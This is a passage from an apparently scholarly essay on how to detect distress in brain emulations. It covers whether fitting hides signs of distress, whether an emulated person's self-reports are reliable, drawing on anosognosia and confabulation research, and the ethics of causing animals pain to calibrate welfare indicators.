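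The connectome and other measurements also limit what an optimizer can change. Ito and colleagues tested this by training some models without the term that keeps synapse strengths close to those measured in mice. Models with and without the term matched the recorded firing about equally well, with median similarity scores of 0.70 and 0.73. But removing the term changed the rules for which neurons connected strongly to each other, so the term had been preventing changes that the firing data did not rule out. A similar term for the pathway from the affective circuits to the face would make it harder for fitting to shrink *b* unnoticed, provided someone had measured that pathway.

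Models fitted to narrow data can also do well on other data. Ito and colleagues trained only on a gray screen and moving stripes, each shown for half a second. Training raised the median similarity between the model's firing and that of living mice viewing natural scenes from 0.24 to 0.65. That is encouraging, but the training and the test both involved vision, in the same part of the brain. Even within vision, fitted models can get individual neurons wrong. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that none of the trained fly vision models gets the preferred direction right for every type of motion-detecting neuron.

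Fitting is therefore most likely to hide distress when the loss includes the sign of distress but not the neurons that produce it, and the data come from animals that could not show what they felt. Modelers can avoid both conditions if they plan before recording from the mouse.

### A test with a planted variable

Nobody seems to have tested whether fitting hides distress, even in a simple model. The experiment proposed below could measure how often fitting hides a state that researchers have deliberately put into a model.

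1. Researchers build a small synthetic brain and plant a variable in it, a group of neurons that harmful input excites. Those neurons make the simulated animal stop feeding, teach it to avoid the place and produce a visible sign.
2. They generate several sets of data from this brain. In one it is undisturbed, in another it is restrained so that the sign cannot appear, and in a third it is free and the sign is visible.
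3. Another team, which does not know about the planted variable, fits 50 models to each set with standard methods and rejects failed runs as it normally would.
4. The first team applies harmful input to every model, including the rejects, and records the planted neurons and the sign.

Each model then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it retained the state and whether it retained the sign. If fitting hides distress, models with the state but no sign should be more common after fitting than before, and most common among those fitted to the restrained brain. Comparing the rejected models with those kept would show how much of the hiding came from selection.

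The researchers should also plant a harmless variable with the same connection strengths as the aversive one, such as a variable that responds to a light and moves an ear, and include its sign in all the data. If its sign faded as often as the aversive variable's, the cause would be that fitting weakens outputs in general, not that the aversive variable's signs were missing from the data.

Similar experiments have been done on ordinary neural activity. Lappalainen and colleagues used one to show that sparse wiring makes activity easier to predict. They built synthetic networks that recognized handwritten digits and treated their wiring as a connectome. They then fitted models to the same task and compared the models' neurons with the originals. When the models also received rough estimates of connection strength, the median correlation between the two was above 0.9 regardless of how dense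 the wiring was. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) likewise compares the true properties with those inferred by several fitting methods. The organizers of the Brain Emulation Challenge could add a planted variable to one of their synthetic circuits.

The loss depends only on numbers, so the planted variable need not feel like anything for the test to work. A few dozen neurons would probably be enough, so the risk of creating a system that suffers would be very small. The result would apply only to the fitting methods and data tested, and larger brains might behave differently. But it would give observers a better estimate of *w*, the chance that a distressed emulation's output channel works. Suppose the planted state survived in 40 of the 50 models fitted to the restrained brain, and only 10 of those 40 still showed the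 sign. An observer of an emulation fitted in the same way would then have reason to put *w* nearer 25 percent than 100.

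## Whether an emulated person's own report would settle the matter

An observer has to infer the emulated mouse's distress from its face, its neurons and a long series of control runs. If the emulation were of a person, the observer could ask. Suppose researchers have emulated Ruth, a woman who agreed to the scan before she died, and the emulation talks much as she did. They ask how she feels, and she says that her back aches and she is frightened.

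### What an answer can add

Ruth's emulation could tell researchers more in words than with a grimace. She could say where it hurts, when the pain began and how much she minds it. She could also describe distress that the living Ruth never had. If the modelers had accidentally given her brain a constant signal of suffocation, she might say that she could not breathe. Researchers can also keep asking new questions, including ones that nobody had in mind when building the model.

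Other human measures also depend on people's reports, including the evidence linking the insula to the unpleasantness of pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain holds that others should respect a person's report of pain. In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam (2025) calls introspection, or observing one's own experience, a basic source of evidence about consciousness, and discusses the view that every other measure derives from it. On that view, the circularity ends with the report, because nothing more basic exists to calibrate it against.

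But the report is also an output, so the first premise of the circle applies to it. Researchers can trust Ruth's words only if the path from her feelings to her words works as it did in the living Ruth. That path is longer than the one from a mouse's feelings to its facial expression, because she has to notice the feeling, judge what it is, and put it into words. Fluent speech is not evidence that the earlier steps work, since a language model trained on Ruth's diary could also produce complaints about her back.

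Neurologists know of several conditions in which people speak normally but are wrong about themselves.

### Paralyzed patients who say they can move

After a stroke in the right half of the brain, some people whose left side is paralyzed say that nothing is wrong with it. Neurologists call this unawareness of one's own deficit anosognosia. *The neurological implications of metacognition* puts its frequency at 10 to 18 percent of acute stroke patients with weakness on one side, while Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, give 20 to 30 percent of patients with right-hemisphere strokes. According to Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, estimates in clinical studies range from under 20 to over 50 percent, partly because the studies use different criteria and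 many patients recover quickly.

Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed stroke patients, excluding those too confused to test. Three days after the stroke, 32 percent of 50 patients were clearly unaware of their weakness. This fell to 18 percent of 44 patients after a week and one of 19 after six months. The patients also predicted how well they would do simple tasks, such as combing their hair or opening a bottle. In the first days, 69 percent overestimated how well they would do tasks that needed the weak arm, while nobody overestimated the good arm. A quarter of an hour after trying the tasks, 47 percent still overestimated what they could do with the weak arm.

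Some of these patients seem to know about the paralysis they deny, because their actions take account of it. In *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, researchers asked 29 patients to grab the examiner's hand with their paralyzed left hand. Seven used the right hand to do it, for example by picking up the limp left hand and carrying it across.

*The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes how the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran looked for such knowledge in another way. He offered three patients a choice between a small prize for a task that needed one hand and a larger prize for a task that needed two. They chose the two-handed task in 15 out of 16 trials, failed, and chose it again. Two similar patients who knew they were paralyzed always chose the one-handed task.

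He then poured cold water into the left ear of one of the three, a 76-year-old he called Mrs. M. Cold water stimulates the balance organs, which send signals to the parts of the brain that keep track of the body. Mrs. M. had denied that she was paralyzed and had said that her left hand belonged to her son. Now she said that the arm was hers and had been paralyzed for several days. When the effect wore off some hours later, she denied the paralysis again and did not remember admitting it. The neuroscientist Edoardo Bisiach had already seen a similar change, lasting between 15 seconds and two hours, in a woman who thought her arm was her mother's. These are reports of single patients, but Mrs. M.'s correct answer about the previous days suggests that her brain had recorded the paralysis while she was denying it.

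One explanation is that the brain predicts how a movement will feel and compares the prediction with the sensations that arrive. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* suggests that patients falsely experience movement when this comparison fails. If so, Mrs. M. may have been right about what she felt and wrong only about her arm, and anosognosia would be weak evidence that people can be wrong about their own pain. But false experiences probably explain only some cases. Nine of the 29 patients claimed that their left hand had grabbed the examiner's, but only three of those nine said they had felt it move, and one of the three was confused about when.

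### Blindness, split brains and swapped photographs

In Anton syndrome, damage to the visual cortex leaves people blind or nearly so, but they say they can see, and they describe scenes they have made up. Neurologists call this confabulation, in which the patient isn't lying but filling a gap with something plausible. McKilliam uses the syndrome as a case in which nobody trusts the report over the other evidence.

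People confabulate about their reasons as well. After surgeons cut the main bundle of fibers between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, the left half, which usually controls speech, may not know what the right half has seen. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of one such patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to choose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not seen the snow, but he still explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

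Healthy people do something similar. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the face they had been handed had.

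These experiments concern the reasons people give, and provide little evidence about whether people can be wrong that something hurts. If Ruth's emulation said she was frightened because the room was dark, researchers should have more confidence in the fear than in the explanation. The fear might come from a faulty connection in her amygdala that she could not notice, and she might blame the dark room because it was the nearest plausible cause. Stroke patients also explain away faults they cannot perceive. *Visuospatial Neglect* describes patients who missed every target on the left of a page and said they were tired or the task was boring.

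### When patients and caregivers disagree

When people with dementia and their caregivers disagree about how good the patient's life is, nobody can check who is right. Many researchers use a scale that Rebecca Logsdon and colleagues introduced in 1999. The patient rates thirteen aspects of life, such as mood, memory, energy and family, from poor (1) to excellent (4), for a total between 13 and 52. A caregiver can rate the patient's life on the same scale. Patients usually give higher totals than their caregivers do, often by a few points, and the gap tends to be wider for patients who are less aware of their condition.

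Researchers disagree about what the gap between patients' and caregivers' ratings means. If unawareness inflates the patients' ratings, the caregivers' may be closer to the truth. But caregivers who are depressed or exhausted tend to rate the patient's life lower, and a patient may have stopped minding losses that still upset her family. It would be reasonable to treat ratings of memory and mood differently. A patient who calls her memory excellent but cannot remember breakfast is wrong, but if she says her mood is good, it is much less clear that her daughter knows better.

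An emulation's keepers would face the same disagreement with less evidence. A daughter has known her mother for decades, but nobody would have known an emulated person with the same fault before.

### What the precedents imply for an emulation

Brain damage can impair self-monitoring, the processes by which a person keeps track of their own body and mind, while leaving speech fluent. A partly accurate emulation might have the same problem, because the modelers would have plenty of recorded speech to fit and test it against but very little data on how Ruth noticed her own feelings. The emulation could report distress it didn't have or fail to report distress it did have.

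| Where the fault lies | She denies distress that she has | She reports distress that she does not have |
|---|---|---|
| The path from affective circuits to self-monitoring | The signal never arrives | Random activity in the path registers as pain |
| The comparison of expectation with sensation | She expects a normal day, and nothing corrects her | She expects her old back pain, and nothing corrects her |
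| Explanation | She puts her unease down to a boring conversation | She notices her racing heart and concludes that she is afraid |
| Speech | Fitting has removed her complaints | Fitting has taught her to repeat the living Ruth's complaints |

The second row is based on research on stroke patients. Vocat and colleagues describe an earlier finding that patients who overestimate themselves seem to rely on what they believed before the stroke. Ruth's emulation would have decades of memories of ordinary days and could answer "I'm fine" based on those memories.

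Vocat and colleagues linked damage to the insula with unawareness of paralysis in the first days after onset, and *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* proposes that explicit awareness of the body requires the insula to represent the body's signals again. An error in copying the insula might therefore change both what an emulated person feels and what she notices.

The parallel has the same limits as the one with brain-injured patients who feel differently, since an emulation's errors need not resemble an injury. Most anosognosia fades within weeks, but an emulation's might be permanent. Clinical frequencies, such as the figure of 32 percent, also can't be used to estimate how often emulations would be wrong about themselves. Even the clinical figures leave out many people, because researchers have often excluded patients whose strokes impaired their language, as Cocchini, Beschin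 and colleagues (2009) point out in *Anosognosia for Motor Impairment Following Left Brain Damage*. The patients show only that someone can converse well and still be wrong about their own condition.

Doctors can also see that Mrs. M.'s arm does not move. Nobody can look at Ruth's pain in that way.

### Catching an error in a report

McKilliam, who doubts that calibration in rounds will work as well for consciousness as it did for heat, is more optimistic about finding errors in particular reports. Some errors are random, such as pressing the wrong button, and averaging over many trials removes them. Others are systematic. One person's "brief glimpse" may be another's "no experience", and asking again will produce the same mismatch. To find these, he proposes three steps:

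1. Start with people's reports as a fallible guide to what they experience.
2. Look for behavior and brain processes that go with the reports so regularly that a shared mechanism is the best explanation.
3. When a report conflicts with the other evidence, use what is known about that mechanism to decide which is wrong.

McKilliam's example is mental imagery. Some people say that they see nothing when they imagine a scene. In most people, imagining a green grid makes them more likely to see green first when each eye is then shown a different grid. Reading a frightening story makes them sweat, and imagining something bright narrows their pupils. People who report no imagery show almost no bias towards green, sweat less at the story and show no significant narrowing of the pupils. If a man reported vivid imagery but showed none of these effects, and the researchers could find no fault in the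 experiments, the best explanation would be that he was mistaken about his own mind. McKilliam admits that the evidence is new and that not all of it agrees. In one study, people with little imagery took longer to rotate an object mentally the further it had to turn, just as others do.

McKilliam uses this to answer two objections. The first is that measures we trust because they agree with reports cannot then overrule a report. He replies that they can, if an error in the report best explains all the data. The second is that siding with either the report or the measures is arbitrary, as it would be if two equally reliable friends disagreed about whether it was raining. He replies that one friend may have been outside, which would be a reason to believe that friend.

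The same method applies to Ruth, who says she is calm although her simulated heart is racing, her palms are sweating and her amygdala is as active as a frightened person's. In a living woman, the best explanation might be that she was afraid and had not noticed or would not say so. Suppose that, for a living person, the chance of a wrong report is 10 percent and the chance that all these signs mislead is 2 percent. If exactly one of them is wrong, it is 84 percent likely to be the report (odds of 0.1 × 0.98 to 0.02 × 0.9). For an emulation, both chances might be 20 percent, because a modeling error could break either the report or the link between fear and its signs. The odds are then even, and there is no independent evidence to show which is wrong.

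McKilliam's method therefore needs evidence that the reports and signs of distress come from the same mechanism in the emulation as in living people. That is a narrower question of fidelity than whether the whole brain is emulated accurately.

A denial of pain is also hard to interpret. McKilliam considers a woman who shows every physical effect of imagery but reports having no imagery. She might be wrong, or her imagery might be unconscious. To decide, he would search the population for people who have only unconscious imagery. If a thorough search found nobody, she would probably be wrong. Patients with asymbolia may be a comparable group for pain, since they can detect a harmful stimulus without minding it. So an emulation with the neural signs of a painful burn could be right if she said it did not bother her.

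As with the grimace, none of this would persuade someone who thinks software cannot feel.

### Questions worth asking

Repeating a question is the simplest check. Of the 29 stroke patients, ten had claimed to move the paralyzed arm and faced the same task again on a later day. Six of those ten gave a different answer the second time. With an emulation, researchers could restore a saved state before each question so that the emulated person would not remember her last answer. They would have to change the wording and the random input each time, because identical inputs would produce an identical answer. Ten consistent answers would rule out a slip, but she could still be making the same error every time.

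Two people may use "mild" and "severe" differently, which causes a systematic error when their reports are compared. Comparing Ruth's emulation with Ruth herself avoids this error, because the emulation would presumably use the words as she did. Researchers would have to question Ruth before the scan. They could ask her to rate forty temperatures on her palm in random order, too many for her to remember, and not use her ratings to fit the emulation. The emulation should then rate the same simulated temperatures in the same way.

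Researchers can use known inputs to test self-monitoring without causing much distress. With the living Ruth's consent, they could occasionally disconnect the emulation's left arm and ask her to raise it, or switch off her vision for a second and ask what she saw. An emulation that claimed to have raised the arm would be showing something like anosognosia. But passing these tests would not show that she monitors pain correctly. Vocat and colleagues found that unawareness of paralysis was unrelated to unawareness of other problems, which suggests that the brain monitors them separately. Researchers should also test mild warmth, itching and hunger, and include trials in which they change nothing to see how often she reports a feeling without a cause.

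They could also give her choices, as Ramachandran did. If she said she was comfortable but always chose to end the session, even when she lost something by doing so, that would be a reason to doubt her words. Finally, they could show her a recording of herself. Kim and colleagues describe a patient who became aware of her paralysis immediately and permanently after watching herself on video, though in another case the unawareness returned.

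The formula for missed distress shows how much such tests could help. Let *w* now be the chance that the path from distress to words works. Suppose a person in distress whose path works says so 95 percent of the time, a person who is not in distress complains 5 percent of the time, and the probability of distress beforehand is 30 percent. If *w* is 70 percent, a denial lowers the probability of distress to 13 percent and a complaint raises it to 85 percent. If passing the tests raises *w* to 90 percent, a denial lowers the probability to 6 percent and a complaint raises it to 88 percent. The tests therefore affect how far researchers should believe Ruth much more when she says she is fine than when she says she is in pain.

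## Whether calibration requires hurting animals

Before her scan, Ruth could agree to rate forty temperatures on her palm and could stop whenever she liked. A mouse can't consent, and researchers may have to cause it distress to learn how distress shows in its face and neurons.

### The case for inflicting pain

To calibrate an indicator, researchers compare readings from animals in a strong state with readings from animals in a weak one. The surest way to know which animals are which is to produce the state, as researchers did with acid when they developed the grimace scale. To check an emulation, researchers can compare an emulated mouse in pain only with neural recordings of a living mouse in pain. A laboratory that wants to do both would have to hurt a mouse while recording from its brain.

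*Painful dilemmas* (Magalhães-Sant’Ana, Sandøe and Olsson, 2009) says that pain researchers normally have to cause pain, and usually can't relieve it with drugs because they are studying the pain. It distinguishes brief tests from longer-lasting models. In the tail-flick test, researchers aim a beam of heat at a rat's tail, and the rat ends the pain by moving its tail. To model chronic pain, they may tie threads around the sciatic nerve or inject cancer cells into the thigh bone. Most of these chronic pain models cause pain in the top two of the four grades doctors use for chronic pain in people.

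The brief tests are easier to defend, but they cover only a small part of what an emulation might feel. Suppose a neuron in the living mouse fires at 5*x* for a harmful stimulus of strength *x*, and its emulated copy fires at 5*x* + 0.05*x*³. The two rates are 10 and 10.4 at strength 2, but 50 and 100 at strength 10. If single measurements in the mouse have a standard deviation of 2, a researcher would need only one measurement at strength 10 to make the difference at least three times its standard error, but about 225 at strength 2, because (3 × 2 / 0.4)² = 225.

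Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues ask whether it is better to cause a lot of pain to a few animals or a little pain to many, and this laboratory would have to choose. It probably couldn't take all 225 measurements from one mouse, since repeating a test seems to change how animals respond. Mild stimuli would not reveal the problem if the emulation went wrong only above some threshold, as the crabs' circuits did in the heat. A laboratory that never sampled severe states would therefore have to extrapolate to judge the emulation's severe states.

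### Pain that would happen anyway

Calibration requires distress to occur, but the researchers doing the calibration don't always have to cause it. According to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026), researchers in the European Union and Norway used animals 8.08 million times in 2023, and 8.7 percent of those uses were severe. Basic research on the nervous system accounted for 88,292 of the severe uses. Filming some of those animals would not injure them further. Similarly, researchers have measured newborns' facial and brain responses during heel pricks needed for blood tests.

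Recording neurons is harder because it usually means opening the skull. But anyone who plans to emulate a mouse has to do that surgery anyway, and could record from the mouse as it recovers. These recordings would cover a small share of its neurons, and painkillers would already have dulled the pain. They would also lack a baseline from before the surgery, so the researchers would have to compare the first days after it with a later week when the mouse seemed well.

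### Giving relief

Researchers can also relieve pain that an animal already has. Danbury et al. (2000), in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, offered lame and sound birds from commercial flocks two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds chose more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and its share of what they ate rose with the severity of their lameness. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* describes similar experiments in which arthritic rats took a painkiller while healthy rats preferred sugar solution.

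Pain relief also changes how birds move. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, lame birds took about 34 seconds to get through an obstacle course without the drug and about 18 seconds with it. Birds that weren't lame took about 11 seconds either way.

*Thermal Nociceptive Threshold Testing Detects Altered Sensory Processing in Broiler Chickens* points out another possible explanation for these results. The drug reduces inflammation, so it may loosen a joint without relieving any pain. This explains the walking better than the choice of feed, since a bird has little reason to prefer a feed that doesn't make it feel better. But the choice experiment has weaknesses too. *Thermal nociception as a measure of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug effectiveness* notes that birds differed in how much they ate and that their lameness varied. In mice, the same drug can affect the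 cage-side behavior researchers use to judge pain.

The larger gap for an emulation is that Danbury et al. measured feeding and the drug in the blood but recorded no neurons. Recording a lame animal's brain before and after a painkiller would show how neural activity changes with relief, but only for pain up to the level the animal already had. The method also spares animals no suffering if the laboratory has to cause the arthritis first.

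Even then, the laboratory could leave fewer animals without pain relief. Magalhães-Sant’Ana and colleagues describe making the untreated group smaller and the treated group larger. If measurements vary equally in both groups, 12 untreated and 60 treated animals give as precise a comparison as 20 of each, because 1/12 + 1/60 = 1/20 + 1/20. The unequal design injures 32 more animals in total but leaves 8 fewer without painkillers.

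### Old recordings, human volunteers and pleasure

Reusing recordings from past experiments would hurt no further animals. But no archive seems to contain recordings of individual neurons across the whole brain of a mouse in pain. Old recordings also come from mice other than the one emulated, so they can't show whether the emulation responds as that mouse would. Their labels may be wrong too. For example, if a floating rat was mislabeled as despairing, a measure calibrated on its recording would detect something other than despair.

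People can say how much something hurts and can withdraw from a study. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) accepts research in which healthy people and patients undergo painful stimuli or wait longer for relief. Researchers can study brief, harmless pain in volunteers, and severe pain in patients whose pain was not caused by research. Scanners cover the whole human brain, but each measurement averages over a great many neurons. Electrodes implanted for treatment can detect single cells, but only a few. Human data would be most useful for emulating people like Ruth. Applying them to a mouse requires the kind of inference from one species to another that failed with the NK1 blockers.

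Calibrating on pleasant states would avoid pain, apart from the surgery needed to record neurons. Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues mention research on whether rats' calls at different pitches reflect their emotional states, and such calls might be a sign to start with. If an emulated rat made them when it found food, without having been fitted to them, we would have more reason to trust its output channel and some of its slow chemistry, but not much more reason to trust its pain circuits. People with damage to the amygdala can lose one kind of fear and keep another, so emulating pleasure accurately is weak evidence of emulating pain accurately.

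### What the rules allow

In 1959, William Russell and Rex Burch set out a three-part principle for research on animals: replacement (using methods without live animals where possible), reduction (using fewer animals) and refinement (causing them less pain). The National Academies' *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain in Laboratory Animals* describes it as an international standard.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) makes the principle law for live vertebrates and for cephalopods such as octopuses. It does not cover worms, flies or emulations. When several methods would work, researchers must favor the one that uses the fewest animals and causes the least pain. The directive also sorts experiments by severity, and the European Union gives examples for most classes.

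| Class | Examples | What a calibration study could record |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | The animal stays under general anesthesia until it dies | No distress |
| Mild | Brief, mildly painful stimuli that the animal can avoid | A flick of the tail |
| Moderate | Opening the skull, with pain relief afterwards | Recovery from the surgery that recording requires |
| Severe | Inescapable electric shocks, or swimming to exhaustion | Extreme fear or pain |
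| Prohibited, except under a safeguard clause | Severe distress that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve | Normally nothing |

The last row means that researchers in Europe who follow the law will normally have to extrapolate to the worst states an emulation could be in. The classes also depend on judging how much an animal suffers, and the National Academies say there are no generally accepted objective criteria for the degree of an animal's pain.

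The limits elsewhere leave room for calibration studies. NIH's *Guideline for Pain and Distress in Laboratory Animals* (2026) requires staff to minimize pain without compromising the aims of the study, and in a calibration study the pain is part of the aim. *Ethical and IACUC Considerations Regarding Analgesia and Pain Management in Laboratory Rodents* (Carbone, 2019) describes scientists asking permission to withhold painkillers because they worry the drugs will affect their results.

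In IASP's first guideline on the subject, *Ethical guidelines for investigations of experimental pain in conscious animals*, Zimmermann (1983) asked researchers to regard the animal "not as an object for exploitation, but as a living individual". According to Magalhães-Sant’Ana and colleagues, IASP also asks researchers to try the painful stimulus on themselves where possible, and to let animals give themselves painkillers if this doesn't interfere with the study. IASP now considers it impractical to write detailed rules for every country. It endorses national and regional rules, and authors must confirm that they followed such rules before publishing in its journal, *Pain*. A task force has been revising the 1983 guideline since 2024. According to IASP's *Presidential Task Force*, the recommendations were due to be ready for approval in February 2026 and introduced at a workshop on October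 29. None of the task force's six working groups is devoted to computer models.

### Whether the harm is worth it

Supporters of a calibration study can argue that it hurts a limited number of mice once, whereas a laboratory could copy an emulation in undetected distress thousands of times. Suppose the study hurts 200 mice for two hours each, or 400 hours in all. Suppose the laboratory will run its emulation 20,000 times for one simulated hour, with a 1-in-15 chance that the emulation is in distress in those runs. The expected distress is about 1,333 hours. Assuming an hour of distress is equally bad for a mouse and an emulation, the study is worthwhile by this argument if it lets the laboratory prevent more than 30 percent of the emulation's expected distress.

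The laboratory could achieve the same reduction without hurting any mice by making 30 percent fewer runs, so only what it would learn from the extra runs could justify the study. In 14 cases out of 15, the mice would have suffered to prevent distress that would not have occurred.

Others object to the arithmetic itself, because the mice who suffer gain nothing. Magalhães-Sant'Ana and colleagues describe a principle of fairness to the individual, under which it is wrong to use fewer animals if those that remain feel more pain than they can adapt to. By this principle, causing 200 mice severe pain would be wrong however many emulations benefited. Defenders of ordinary pain research can answer that abandoning it would also harm patients who are already in pain. That reply is much weaker here, because emulated mice will need protection only if someone decides to make them.

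The third dispute concerns replacement. The European Union's final goal is to replace all experiments on live animals as soon as science allows. Emulations are supposed to help, but validating one might first take 200 more mice. A single laboratory that used 20 mice a year would need ten years to make up for them by using the emulation instead. A hundred such laboratories sharing the emulation would need about five weeks. This saving depends on those laboratories actually giving up mice, and on no new strain or drug requiring another study.

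### How much new pain each view would need

If an accurate copy must come first, researchers have to cause some new distress in every mouse they plan to emulate, because recordings from other mice can't replace its own. Recovery from the implant surgery, a brief heat test and a short exposure to carbon dioxide might be enough for a first check of the affective circuits. Together they would cause each mouse mild to moderate distress.

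Reusing distress tests already validated in animals requires the least new pain of the three approaches that involve validation. Researchers have already calibrated the grimace scale in living mice, so most of the new painful tests would be on emulations. If emulations can feel, this shifts the pain from animals to emulations and may increase it.

Calibrating in rounds would probably require the most harm to animals, and nobody could say in advance how much, because any disagreement might send researchers back to living mice. They could answer some questions with surgical patients, painkillers and old recordings. They should fix the number of animals before the first round, since there will always be a reason to use another.

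A laboratory that protects emulations before validating them does not have to cause new pain for calibration. But if it later wanted to relax its precautions for an emulation with working affective circuits, it would need evidence from one of the other approaches. If it ran no emulations in the meantime, it might keep experimenting on living mice.

None of the four views gives a good reason to cause severe, lasting pain. Researchers can instead stop an emulation when its activity goes outside the range they have recorded in living mice. They would then stop the emulated mouse that cowers in its quiet cage, without first finding out whether it is afraid.
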